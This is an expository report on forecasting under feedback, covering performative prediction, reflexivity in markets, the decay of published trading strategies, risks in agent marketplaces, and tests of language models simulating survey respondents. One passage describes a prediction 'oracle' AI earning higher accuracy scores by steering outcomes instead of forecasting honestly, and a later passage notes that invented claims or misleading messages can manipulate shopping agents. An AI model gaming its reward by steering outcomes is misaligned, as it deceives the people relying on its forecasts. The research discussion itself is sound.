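The four studies also differ in how much their success proves. A researcher who knows the outcome can try several models and report the one that matches it. In the earlier refund example, anyone who had seen the results at the higher approval rate could have picked the one formula that matched them and presented it as a tested model. Todd and Wolpin partly avoided this problem by keeping the experimental results out of the fitting. But Pathak and Shi point out that a researcher who holds data back can still estimate several models and publish the successful one, and that even hearsay about the outcome can unconsciously influence modelling decisions. The same concern applies to language models asked to predict experiments, since the published results may be in their training data.

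A forecast published beforehand removes that freedom. Pathak and Shi posted their model, their predictions and the measures they would use to judge them. They couldn't finish estimating the more elaborate model in time, so they committed to its exact specification. They had also put on record that they expected the logit model to beat the rule of thumb in both grades, so they had to explain why it hadn't. To their knowledge, theirs was the first study since BART to publish a choice model's predictions before a reform and then compare them with the outcome.

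The record should include a margin of error, which developers can test before the rules change. Pathak and Shi tested theirs by using 2012 data to forecast 2013 outcomes, since the menus were the same in both years. Their 95% ranges contained the actual result only about 70% of the time. A forecast that is already overconfident under unchanged rules will probably do worse after a change.

Successful forecasts are also more likely to become known. If forty teams each have a one-in-five chance of coming close and only the successful ones publish, readers will see about eight accurate forecasts and no failures. Examining every case reduces this bias, and in 1989 Don Pickrell did so for all ten federally funded American rail projects then in operation. According to Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit*, the forecasts exceeded actual ridership by 65% on average.

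Those rail forecasts don't test choice models fairly, because early federal funding favoured projects with high projected ridership for their cost, so optimistic forecasts could help win money. The magazine attributes a later improvement in accuracy to a change that gave the forecasts less weight. But models built to represent people's or firms' decisions have failed too. Pathak and Shi cite a 2006 study by Peters in which simulations of airline mergers did not accurately predict ticket prices after the mergers. Developers will create the same bias if they publish a simulation's forecast only after a successful launch. Recording forecasts publicly before each launch would preserve the failures as well.

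## Can a forecast stay right once people act on it?

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome. There was little risk of this in Boston, where parents ranking schools had little reason to care what two economists had predicted, but the risk is serious for a bank whose customers read that it will fail. Whereas the Lucas critique concerns errors that follow a rule change, a forecast, or a decision based on it, can change what people do even when the rules stay the same. Computer scientists call such predictions performative.

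### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he believed that a forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that necessarily invalidated it.

A forecast can come true because people act on it. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) describes an invented bank in 1932 that is sound until rumours of insolvency spread. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queues alarm others, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads to behaviour which makes the belief come true. He notes that astronomers don't have this problem, since predicting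 the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect its orbit. He calls the opposite case, a forecast that fails because people respond to it, a "suicidal prophecy". For example, if drivers hear that a road is clear, enough of them may take it to cause congestion.

A self-fulfilling forecast is hard to expose because the forecaster can point to the outcome as proof. Merton's remedy was to see what happens when people abandon the belief. Many white American trade unionists excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Exclusion left those workers with few jobs besides replacing strikers, so many did break strikes. Merton reported that strikebreaking by Black workers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had admitted them.

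### The fixed-point reply

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied to Morgenstern's doubt by distinguishing private forecasts, which nobody else sees, from public ones. They asked whether a public forecast could allow for its own effect. Let *p* be the forecast and R(*p*) the outcome that follows when people hear it. The forecast is correct if

R(*p*) = *p*

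Mathematicians call such a *p* a fixed point. Suppose a bridge will have a 30-minute delay if nobody publishes a forecast, and each minute of forecast delay diverts enough drivers to shorten the real delay by half a minute. The real delay is then R(*p*) = 30 − 0.5*p*. If a traffic service publishes the private forecast of 30 minutes, the delay will be 15 minutes. The fixed point is 20, because a published forecast of 20 minutes leads to a 20-minute delay.

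A fixed point must exist if the outcome stays within set limits and R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Suppose *p* and R(*p*) both lie between 0 and 100. Then R(*p*) − *p* is at least zero when *p* = 0 and at most zero when *p* = 100. Because R is continuous, the difference must equal zero at some *p* from 0 to 100, and that forecast is correct. Herbert Simon published the same argument in 1954 for election forecasts, which can help either the leading candidate or the underdog.

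The response R can be discontinuous. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the field, gives an example in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise, so no forecast is correct. Human drivers have different thresholds for changing route, which smooths R, but a thousand copies of one navigation agent may all switch at the same forecast, making R jump.

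Even when a correct public forecast exists, finding it may be impractical. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that forecasters would have to know R, including how far people will believe them. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist in an otherwise well-behaved economy unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. But *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that accurate predictions can always be computed efficiently, no matter how they influence the data. Accuracy here is a statistical property of many predictions together. In the example with the jump at ½, a forecaster who alternated between 0.49 and 0.50 would be wrong every time but almost exactly right on average.

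There may also be several fixed points. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding traffic are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, "everyone will withdraw" and "nobody will withdraw" are both correct forecasts. Whichever forecast is published then comes true, so its accuracy is not evidence that the forecaster understood the bank.

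### Reflexivity and the option formula

Reflexivity is the two-way influence between what participants believe about a system and what the system does. The investor George Soros popularised the term in finance with *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), where he argued that share prices can change the condition of companies as well as reflect it. One of his examples was the 1960s boom in American conglomerates. Suppose a conglomerate has 100 shares priced at $20 and earns $100, or $1 per share. It issues 50 new shares to buy a company that also earns $100 but costs only $1,000. Its earnings per share rise to $1.33, although neither business has improved. Investors who mistake this for growth bid up the share price, so the conglomerate can make its next purchase with fewer new shares. The cycle can continue until investors lose confidence.

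Soros's account is vague as a general theory of markets. It doesn't specify how strongly beliefs affect companies or when a boom will turn, so a continued rise and a crash both fit it. In the terms used above, Soros doesn't say what R is. The theory is also hard to test in principle because, as Palacio-Vera notes, a self-fulfilling forecast can confirm a false theory and a self-defeating one can refute a correct theory. A narrower claim about one market and one formula is easier to check.

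The Black-Scholes formula, published in 1973, calculates the price of an option, which is a contract giving the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. Its inputs are the asset's current price, the set price, the time until the option expires, the interest rate and the asset's volatility, meaning how much its price fluctuates. All of these are known except volatility, so traders can use the formula to calculate the volatility implied by an option's market price. If the formula is right, all options on the same asset with the same expiry date should imply the same volatility.

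Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo studied the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which opened in the same year. In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, they argue that the formula succeeded because markets changed to fit its assumptions more closely and because traders used it for arbitrage, or profiting from price discrepancies. If an option sold for $6 and the formula gave $5, a trader could sell the option and buy shares to offset the risk. Many such sales would push the price towards $5 and eliminate the profit.

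The fit worsened after 19 October 1987, when American share prices fell by about 20% in a day. Athenarium's *Derivatives, marijuana and thalidomide* describes how a "volatility skew" then appeared in option prices as traders began to allow for crashes. Options that protect against a large fall now cost more than the formula would suggest. MacKenzie (2006) suggests that portfolio insurance, a practical use of option theory, may have made the crash worse. Portfolio insurers sold as prices fell to limit their losses. This is harmless when few investors do it, but on a large scale the sales lower prices further and trigger more sales. If so, the formula's users helped to make it wrong, because it assumes that prices move smoothly. MacKenzie calls this counterperformativity. *Counterperformativity*, by MacKenzie and Bamford, uses the crash as its main example of how hedging with a model can stop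 prices from moving as the model assumes.

The earlier improvement may instead have come from the opening of the Chicago exchange, which could have improved prices without any formula. Mixon (2009), in *Option Markets Implied Volatility*, found that implied volatility moved much closer to the volatility that actually followed as soon as trading began there, and he credits the exchange. He also found a volatility skew in nineteenth-century option prices. The skew after 1987 may therefore have been a return to normal, but its earlier absence still needs explaining, and traders' use of the formula is a plausible explanation. The exchange and the formula arrived in the same year, so their effects are hard to separate.

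### Retraining a model that changes its own data

Perdomo and colleagues extend the problem to machine-learning models, which make many predictions and which developers regularly retrain on new data. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, or in the simplest case for a single prediction. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying θ. A loss function ℓ(*z*; θ) measures how badly θ predicts a data point *z*. The average loss after deployment is the performative risk:

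PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ), with *z* drawn from D(θ)

θ appears twice, because it makes the prediction and also affects the data. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible PR(θ). It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that this one produces. Retraining a stable model returns the same model. It is the machine-learning counterpart of a forecast that stays right after publication, although a stable model may still make errors.

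Suppose the outcome *z* has mean 10 + 0.5θ, where θ is the prediction, and the loss is the squared error (*z* − θ)². The best prediction for any fixed set of data is its mean. A developer who starts at θ = 0 observes a mean of 10, so the retrained model predicts 10. That raises the mean to 15, and further retraining gives 17.5 and 18.75, halving the remaining distance to 20 each round. If the mean is instead 10 + 1.2θ, retraining gives 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and the predictions grow without limit. A fixed point still exists at −50, but retraining moves the predictions away from it.

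The general condition for convergence is

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If θ changes by one unit, the distribution moves by at most ε, measured as the average distance probability must move to turn the old distribution into the new one. The number γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves as θ changes, and a larger γ means the retrained model moves less when the data change. The number β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or θ change. Under this condition, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1, which the example with 0.5 meets and the one with 1.2 doesn't.

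The theorem assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same distribution, so it doesn't cover people who remember earlier deployments or gradually lose trust. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a credit-scoring simulator with real applicant data, but they had to invent the rule by which applicants changed their behaviour. A developer would need to estimate ε from actual deployments before relying on the condition.

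### When the best prediction is not an honest one

In the example with a mean of 10 + 0.5θ, the stable and optimal points coincide. If θ affects only the mean, the performative risk is the outcome's variance plus (10 − 0.5θ)², which is lowest at the stable point, θ = 20.

Perdomo and colleagues give a case in which the stable point and the optimum differ. Each person has a feature *X* that is either 1 or −1, the model predicts an event with probability ½ + θ*X*, and the true probability is ½ + μ*X* + εθ*X*. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), but the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both 0.2, the stable model predicts 75% for a person with *X* = 1, and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83.3%, and the event happens 76.7% of the time. The optimal model overstates the probability, yet its average squared error is lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because the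 higher prediction makes the event more likely and therefore easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, which means fitting the data as they are. The same problem arises with an "oracle" AI, a system built only to answer questions. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* shows that rewarding an oracle for accuracy need not produce honest predictions, since the oracle can also score better by making the world more predictable. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson propose leaving the prediction's effect on the outcome out of the training signal, so that the oracle isn't rewarded for steering. Ordinary retraining doesn't reward steering either, because each round fits the model to the latest data without accounting for how its predictions will change future data.

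### What survives strong feedback

Real platforms may influence their users too strongly for ε < γ/β to hold. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can still find something useful if part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. Hardt calls this part the stable signal. An example is the quality of a video whose watch time also depends on how prominently the platform displays it. The developer must regularise the model by adding a penalty δ for large predictions. For squared error, the penalty divides each retrained prediction by 1 + δ.

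Suppose video A's mean watch time is 10 + 1.2θ and video B's is 5 + 1.2θ, where θ is the prediction for that video. Without a penalty, both predictions grow without limit as the platform retrains. With a penalty of δ = 0.5, they settle at 33.3 and 16.7. Even if the predictions start at 0 for A and 100 for B, A overtakes B in the ninth round. The settled predictions rank the videos correctly but are still too low, because they produce actual watch times of 50 and 25.

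When only the ranking matters, the developer can instead rescale all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that, however strong the positive feedback is, the ranking then approaches that of the stable signal from every starting point except the exactly opposite one. In his example, clicks depend 90% on display rank and 10% on quality. By his formula, reducing the initial error to a tenth could then take 22 rounds, or almost two years of monthly retraining.

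These ranking results assume that the model influences every item equally. If the feedback for video B were 1.4 instead of 1.2, its prediction would settle at 50, above A's 33.3. The stable signal could also be something other than quality, such as a seller's speed in a market of shopping agents that accept the first offer.

### A simulation report that changes the release

An ecosystem simulation becomes performative, meaning that its forecast affects the outcome, when a company uses its results to decide which agents to release. Suppose a platform simulates a shopping agent that serves a quarter of its customers and finds that 2% of purchases are fraudulent. The agent attracts more fraudsters as it gains customers, so the true rate is 1% plus 4% times its share of customers. The platform sets that share at 1 − *p*/5, where *p* is the reported percentage. After the 2% report, it gives the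 agent 60% of its customers, and fraud rises to 3.4%. It reruns the simulation at 60% and cuts the share to 32%, which brings fraud down to 2.3%. If the platform keeps following this rule, the revisions shrink until fraud settles at about 2.8% and the share at 44%. If the fraud rate rose by 6% times the share instead of 4%, the revisions would grow.

The developer can avoid these swings by reporting the fraud rate for each possible share, for example 2% at a 25% share and 3.4% at a 60% share. The platform's choice of share then can't make the report wrong. But a fraudster who learns which manipulation succeeded in the simulation will use it, which will raise the fraud rate at every share. The developer could keep such details private and deposit the full forecast with an outside body to publish after the launch.

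A warning is hard to check once a company heeds it. If the report predicts widespread fraud and the company withholds the agent, no fraud occurs, whether or not the warning was correct. Releasing the agent to a small group of customers would provide some evidence while limiting the harm, though fraudsters may ignore an agent that so few people use.

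## How quickly do trading strategies lose their profits once others copy them?

Finance researchers have published hundreds of trading strategies that would have made money in the past. Later prices show that, on average, roughly half of the profit disappears after publication. Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to copying, since some strategies never worked as well as their inventors believed, and the market has changed.

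### How copying removes a profit

Investors use the word alpha for the part of a return that is not a reward for taking market risk:

alpha = strategy's average return − β × market's average return

A strategy's alpha is its return minus β times the market's return, where both returns are net of the interest on cash and β measures how strongly the strategy moves with the market. If β is 1, a strategy that earns 9% while the market earns 7% has an alpha of 2%. Traders look for alpha with backtests, which are simulations that apply a trading rule to past prices and add up what it would have earned. A backtest usually assumes the trader could have bought at the recorded prices, which is reasonable for one small trader but not for a thousand. Crowding means many investors hold similar positions because they follow similar strategies.

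Suppose a share trades at $100 because most investors have overlooked something, and it will be worth $110 in a year. A backtest of such cases shows a 10% profit. If every $1 million of purchases raises the price by $1, then after copiers have spent $4 million the next buyer pays $104 and earns 5.8%. At $108 the profit is 1.9%, and if trading costs $2 per share, nobody has a reason to buy more. Copying therefore stops before it removes all the profit, and it should remove more where shares are cheaper to trade. The earliest buyers gain from being copied because their shares quickly rise from $100 to $108, so a strategy can look better than ever while copying uses up its future profit.

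### Returns before and after publication

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff studied 97 company characteristics that earlier research had found to predict share returns, such as past returns, debt, and sales relative to share price. For most of them, they formed a portfolio that bought the most promising fifth of shares and sold short the least promising fifth (borrowing shares and selling them, in the hope of buying them back for less). They compared returns in the years the original researchers had studied, in the gap between the end of those data and publication (56 months on average), and after publication, up to 2013.

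The average portfolio earned 0.58% a month in the original data. Compared with that, monthly returns were 0.15 percentage points (26%) lower between the end of the data and publication, and 0.34 points (58%) lower after publication. If the original researchers had partly been lucky, their luck should have ended with their data, so the 26% decline includes all of this statistical bias. But some traders read research before publication, and their trades also lower returns in that period. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as an upper limit on statistical bias and the remaining 32 percentage points of the 58% decline as a lower limit on the effect of publication.

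The 32 points are a lower limit only if nothing else reduced returns between the two periods, but trading, for example, became much cheaper over these decades. To allow for such changes, McLean and Pontiff compared each portfolio with the average of all the portfolios in the same month. The decline was then 53% after publication and 31% in the gap before publication, which leaves about 22 points to attribute to publication.

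Trading records are more direct evidence of copying. In the original data, short sellers had borrowed slightly more of the shares a strategy would sell than of those it would buy. The difference was 0.14% of all shares outstanding, and it roughly tripled after publication. Returns also stayed higher for strategies that relied on shares that are risky or expensive to trade, as expected from the $2 trading cost in the example.

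Returns declined gradually. They were almost unchanged in the first year after the original data ended, then fell by more than 0.2 points and stayed near that lower level until two years after publication. They were 0.41 points below the original level in the third year after publication and 0.43 points below it in the fourth, but only 0.21 points below it in the fifth. McLean and Pontiff warn that these yearly estimates are imprecise.

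### Chance, copying or a changed market

The possible causes of decay differ in when returns should fall and in which strategies should be affected.

| Cause | When returns should fall | Effect on unpublished strategies |
|---|---|---|
| The original result was partly chance | As soon as the original data end | The same, if researchers selected them in the same way |
| Other traders copy the strategy | As traders learn about it | Little, unless they resemble published ones |
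| The market changes | Around the same date for many strategies | The same |

If researchers test 1,000 worthless strategies, about 50 will pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance. But Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, argue that many published results are too strong to be luck. A t-statistic is an average return divided by its standard error, and a worthless strategy has about one chance in 16,000 of a value above 4. Of the 207 published predictors they examined, 74 had t-statistics above 4. Based on three separate sets of estimates, they conclude that statistical bias accounts for 10% to 15% of the returns originally reported. This is more precise than McLean and Pontiff's 26%, which is compatible with anything from 0% to 46%. Returns eventually fall by about 50%, and Chen and Zimmermann attribute the rest of that decline to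 real changes in the returns investors could expect.

Evidence from other countries complicates the claim that copying erodes profits. In *Anomalies across the globe*, Jacobs and Müller (2018) tested 241 strategies in 39 stock markets from 1980 to 2015. In the United States, returns fell by 62% after publication, close to McLean and Pontiff's figure. None of the other 38 markets showed a reliable decline, although investors there could read the same journals. Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to investing across borders kept copiers out of those markets. Some of their tests support this explanation, finding a decline in major foreign markets when they included only shares in large companies or strategies that had been about as profitable there as in the United States.

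Luck could also explain the difference between countries. Researchers discovered most of these strategies in American data, so luck would have inflated the original American returns but not the foreign ones. Only the American returns would then have fallen as the luck ran out. Jacobs and Müller estimate how large this effect could be by using foreign returns from after the original studies' data ended, which could not have influenced the choice of strategies. These were about two thirds of the original American returns, so luck could account for at most about a third of those.

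A 2018 study by Linnainmaa and Roberts supports a larger role for chance. It tested 36 accounting-based strategies on years before and after the original data. Alpha was about 60% lower in both periods, and nobody could have been copying the strategies in the earlier one. Markets may have worked differently then, but the result is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 10% to 15% for the effect of chance.

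In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) found that the Sharpe ratio of trading strategies, which is return divided by volatility, fell by 43% on average after publication. They also tested whether investors could have predicted which strategies would decay most. The best predictor was the year of publication, which explained 30% of the variation in decay between strategies. The expected loss was five percentage points greater for each later year of publication. Signs that researchers had fitted a strategy too closely to their data, such as complicated formulas and profits that depended on a few extreme observations, explained another 15%. Measures of how easily others could copy a strategy explained almost nothing more.

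This doesn't rule out copying. Copying may have become faster over the years, so the year of publication could reflect copying as well as overfitting. It could also reflect a changed market, because the later returns of a strategy published in 2008 all come from recent years. Falck and colleagues also found that profits fell very fast, possibly too fast for copying to explain. The fall began about eighteen months before publication, which they consider consistent with early drafts circulating. In McLean and Pontiff's sample, studies became public on average a year before the journal printed them. Falck and colleagues conclude that both copying and overfitting contributed to the fall.

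A comparison with unpublished strategies gives less support to copying as the cause of the decline. For *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) had a computer test 29,000 accounting ratios without any theory about why they should work. They selected those that did well in the years covered by the original studies, then tracked both groups after those years. The published strategies kept 53% of their original returns and the computer's kept 51%. If publication caused most of the decline, the computer's strategies should have kept more. However, their original returns may have owed more to luck, and many used the same ideas as published strategies, such as selling short companies that invest heavily. Traders copying the published version would then have moved the prices of many of the same shares.

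In the same study, returns from trading on the ratios that worked best from 1963 to 1980 held up on average until 2004, then fell to about 40% of their original level. Luck can't explain returns that lasted until 2004, so either the market changed or copying increased. The two explanations are hard to separate because cheap trading and online journals changed the market and also made copying easier.

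### August 2007

Crowding can spread losses among investors as well as remove a strategy's profit. McLean and Pontiff found that before publication, a strategy's returns moved with those of other unpublished strategies and were unrelated to those of published ones. After publication, this reversed. When the other published strategies gained 1% on average, a published strategy tended to gain about 0.64%. A likely reason is that the same investors were now trading all of them, so one investor's losses could affect the rest.

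Some funds that chose shares by computer suffered unprecedented losses in the week of 6 August 2007. Khandani and Lo's *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* quotes the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, who described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Even one such move would be practically impossible if daily returns followed a normal distribution, so the funds' risk models had left something out.

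Khandani and Lo think the other funds caused the losses. Suppose a fund has $1 million of its own and $7 million of borrowed money, and holds $8 million of shares. A rival with the same shares sells in a hurry, and their price falls by 2%. The fund loses $160,000, or 16% of its own money. It now holds $7.84 million of shares on $840,000 of its own. To bring its holdings back to eight times its own money, it must sell $1.12 million of shares, a seventh of what it holds. That sale lowers the price again and forces the next fund to sell. This is a case of reflexivity, and it can happen even if nothing has changed at the companies whose shares the funds hold.

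To test this explanation, Khandani and Lo simulated portfolios based on five common ways of valuing shares. In the version published in 2011, the returns suggest that funds began unwinding their positions in July and continued until the end of the year. They identify two bursts of selling, one lasting 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening of trading until 1 p.m. They also simulated a market maker, a trader who profits by buying from people in a hurry to sell and selling to people in a hurry to buy. This simulated trader made money before and after that week but lost heavily during it. Khandani and Lo infer that real market makers began withdrawing their money on 8 August, which left fewer buyers when the funds most needed them.

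The evidence is indirect, since simulated portfolios can't show what the funds held, and Khandani and Lo call their explanation a conjecture. If they are right, backtesting each strategy on its own could not have revealed the danger, because a backtest uses past prices, not data on who else held the same shares or how much they had borrowed.

### Trading signals from language models

A trader can also ask a language model whether a news story will raise a company's share price, and buy or sell based on the answer. A backtest of this strategy has an additional flaw because the model's training data may include what happened after the story was published. This can happen when a model trained on text up to 2024 predicts the effect of a headline from 2019. Removing the company's name helps only if the model can't identify the event from the other details. The safest test uses only news published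 after the model's training data end.

A strategy's t-statistic is roughly its yearly Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. Such a test would therefore need about four years for a good strategy, with a ratio of 1, to reach a t-statistic of 2, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model.

Copying could also be faster than it was for published research. A trader who reads a journal article must still collect data and write a program, whereas thousands of subscribers to one language model can ask it about the same headline within seconds. If they get the same answer, they will compete for the same shares, and the profit should shrink as more of them join. This follows from how copying works, but we can't estimate how fast the profit would shrink from the decay of published strategies. A trader could test for faster copying by checking whether prices now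 move sooner after the news, leaving less profit for anyone who trades a minute later.

### What carries over to agents

The fast sellers' advantage in Magentic Marketplace would disappear if every seller bought the same reply system, and they would all still be paying for it. A developer can test for this effect by simulating a strategy with 1%, 10% and 50% of participants using it.

Luck can also influence which simulated agent a team selects, as it does with trading strategies. A team that simulates fifty versions of an agent and releases the one with the highest score should expect a lower score in use, even if nobody adapts. Running the chosen version again with new random customers would remove most of this overestimate. To detect an agent whose advantage comes from a few lucky runs, the team could also recalculate its score without the most influential runs, much as Falck and colleagues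 recalculated each strategy's profit without the most influential 0.1% of observations.

Agents from different companies that run on the same language model closely resemble the trading funds that held similar positions in August 2007. A misleading message that makes one agent cancel its orders may make all of them cancel at once. Testing each company's agent alone would miss this, so a simulation should vary how many agents share a model.

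The size of the decline in trading profits does not carry over to many agent ecosystems. Share prices correct themselves because each copier makes the strategy less profitable for the next, and because anyone who notices a wrong price can earn money by trading against it. Many agent ecosystems do not correct themselves this way. If an invented award in a restaurant's description fools shopping agents, more restaurants will invent awards. Each restaurant may gain less than the first did, but customers lose more, and the trick works until a developer or the platform stops it. Sellers' pricing algorithms may even learn to avoid competing with each other.

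Some advantages also last after others copy them. A shopping agent that ignores false claims protects its customer just as well when every other agent ignores them too, and fraud may become less common because it is no longer profitable. A developer therefore has to ask whether each new user of a strategy makes it less valuable to the others, and whether anyone gains by correcting the agents' mistakes, rather than simply reducing a simulated benefit by 58%.

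## Do simulated people respond to something new as real people do?

Many ecosystem simulations need to model human customers as well as agents. The economists who forecast Boston's school choices had years of real rankings. A developer with a new product usually has no comparable data and instead instructs a language model to act as the customers. These models are trained on a vast amount of writing by and about people, so the method might work even for a product nobody has used.

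Researchers can test this by simulating an experiment that has already been run with people. The main quantity to compare is the treatment effect, the difference an intervention makes to an outcome.

### Seventy survey experiments

The strongest evidence that simulated people respond as real people do comes from a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. In a typical experiment, researchers show some participants a message, such as an argument for a policy, and then ask everyone the same questions. The team gave GPT-4 profiles of invented participants, including their age, education, ethnicity, gender and party. GPT-4 answered the questions with and without the message, and the difference between the average answers was the predicted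 effect.

The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, report a correlation of about 0.85 (1 would be perfect) for an earlier version of the study. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people asked to predict the results. The economist Bickley writes in a commentary that combining the two kinds of forecast worked better than either alone.

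GPT-4 might simply have reproduced results from its training data, but the correlation was also high for studies that had not been published or posted online by the time those data ended. Hullman and colleagues note that, in a review of 53 comparisons between language models and human participants, this was the only one that used scenarios new to the model.

The check rules out memorised results, but an unpublished experiment can still resemble published ones. A new message about vaccination is similar to hundreds of older ones, whereas people have written much less about anything like living with an agent that does their shopping. GPT-4's predictions also correlated less strongly with the 606 effects in a second set of 15 megastudies, which are large studies that test many interventions at once, though the correlations were still comparable to those of expert forecasters. The German newspaper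 taz reports in *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* that these studies included field experiments, which measure what people do in everyday settings.

Another large test shows that a simulation can reproduce most real effects and still be poor at screening out false ones. Cui and colleagues had language models repeat 156 experiments from psychology and management. Hullman and colleagues report that the models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human experiment had found none.

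Suppose a company has 100 ideas, of which 20 work. At those rates, a company that relied on the simulation would approve about 16 of the 20 good ideas and 66 of the 80 useless ones. About 20% of the approved ideas would work, the same share as if the company had picked at random. This calculation is pessimistic because the two percentages are maxima that may come from different models, and some of the human experiments may have been too small to detect a real effect.

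The models did worse on socially sensitive subjects such as race and gender, where the share of main effects they reproduced fell from 77% to 42%. They also did worse on interactions, where the size of an effect depends on something else. *The AI interviewer* cites a count across 154 of these experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 47% of interactions, compared with 76% of main effects. Developers often need to know about interactions, for example whether a warning label deters new customers more than experienced ones.

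### Right order, wrong size

In the 70 survey experiments, GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Predictions can be this far off and still correlate highly with the real effects. Suppose four messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and the simulation predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8. The correlation is exactly 1, because multiplying every prediction by the same positive number doesn't change it. A campaign could use these predictions to choose the best message, but if it needs a gain of 3 points to cover its costs, it might pay for the second message, which raises support by only 2.

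Simulated people may exaggerate effects partly because they are too alike. Hullman and colleagues cite several studies in which language models' answers varied less than human answers. Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation of the answers to compare results across scales. If a message raises support by 2 points, the standardised effect is 0.1 when human answers have a standard deviation of 20, but 0.2 when simulated answers have a standard deviation of 10. Low variation can't be the whole explanation if the unstandardised effects are also too large. According to taz, human forecasters overestimated effects too, so the cause may not be specific to language models.

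Halving every prediction would not correct them all, because the factor of two doesn't hold everywhere. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) used data from past experiments by the media site Upworthy. The unadjusted predictions recovered only 39% of the human effect, so they needed to be multiplied by about 2.6. Halving them would have left about 20%.

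Even the order is unreliable when effects are small. Hullman and colleagues describe simulated social situations, including an auction and bargaining over a mug, in which a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects. Both errors were among the smaller effects. Developers comparing two versions of an established product are usually looking for small differences, so they are more likely to encounter such errors than researchers testing very different messages.

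### Realistic answers can give wrong effects

Nobody has data on a product's effects before it is released, so developers tend to check whether simulated people give realistic answers to questions that real people have already answered. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested whether this check predicts how accurately simulations estimate treatment effects.

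Li and Ji used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw either one of 11 interventions about climate change or none. It measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, measured as the number of trees (up to eight) that participants earned by working on a task. They converted all three to scales of 0 to 100. Three small language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) predicted each participant's answers from a profile. For comparison, Li and Ji fitted two ordinary regression models to human answers.

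| Average error, in points out of 100 | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Treatment effects | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models' errors were only 1.07 times as large as the regressions' on individual answers, but 2.10 times as large on treatment effects. The language models did worst on action, where they missed individual participants' scores by more than 40 points on average, compared with 15 to 18 for belief and policy support. Their largest errors in treatment effects were also for action.

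Realism was no better at predicting where the simulated effects would be accurate. For GPT-4o-mini, three countries were among both the ten with the most realistic answers and the ten with the most accurate effects. Two lists of ten drawn at random from the 62 countries would typically share one or two.

A treatment effect is a difference between two averages, so its error is also a difference:

error in the effect = error in the treated group's average − error in the control group's average

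Suppose one prompt makes simulated people 10 points too favourable in both the treated and control groups. The errors cancel, so the estimated effect is exactly right. Another prompt makes them 3 points too favourable in the treated group and 3 points too unfavourable in the control group, so the estimated effect is 6 points too high. A developer who chooses prompts by realism will still prefer the second prompt, because its answers are closer to those of real people.

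Li and Ji picked two prompts using only people from the control group, since a developer with an untried product has no treated people to compare with. One of these prompts showed the model the real answers of six similar participants. It gave the most realistic answers with all three language models, but it increased the error in treatment effects in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. With Claude 3 Haiku, the error for the action outcome rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

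The other prompt made the model work out a person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before answering. It reduced the error in treatment effects in 8 of the 9 combinations but did not consistently make the answers more realistic, so a developer who kept only the most realistic prompt would have discarded it.

Li and Ji trace part of the problem to a stronger link between belief and action in simulated participants than in real people. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with action (earning trees) among human participants, but 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini. When Li and Ji removed or reversed the persuasive content of an intervention, the simulated effects on attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but the effects on action followed no consistent pattern.

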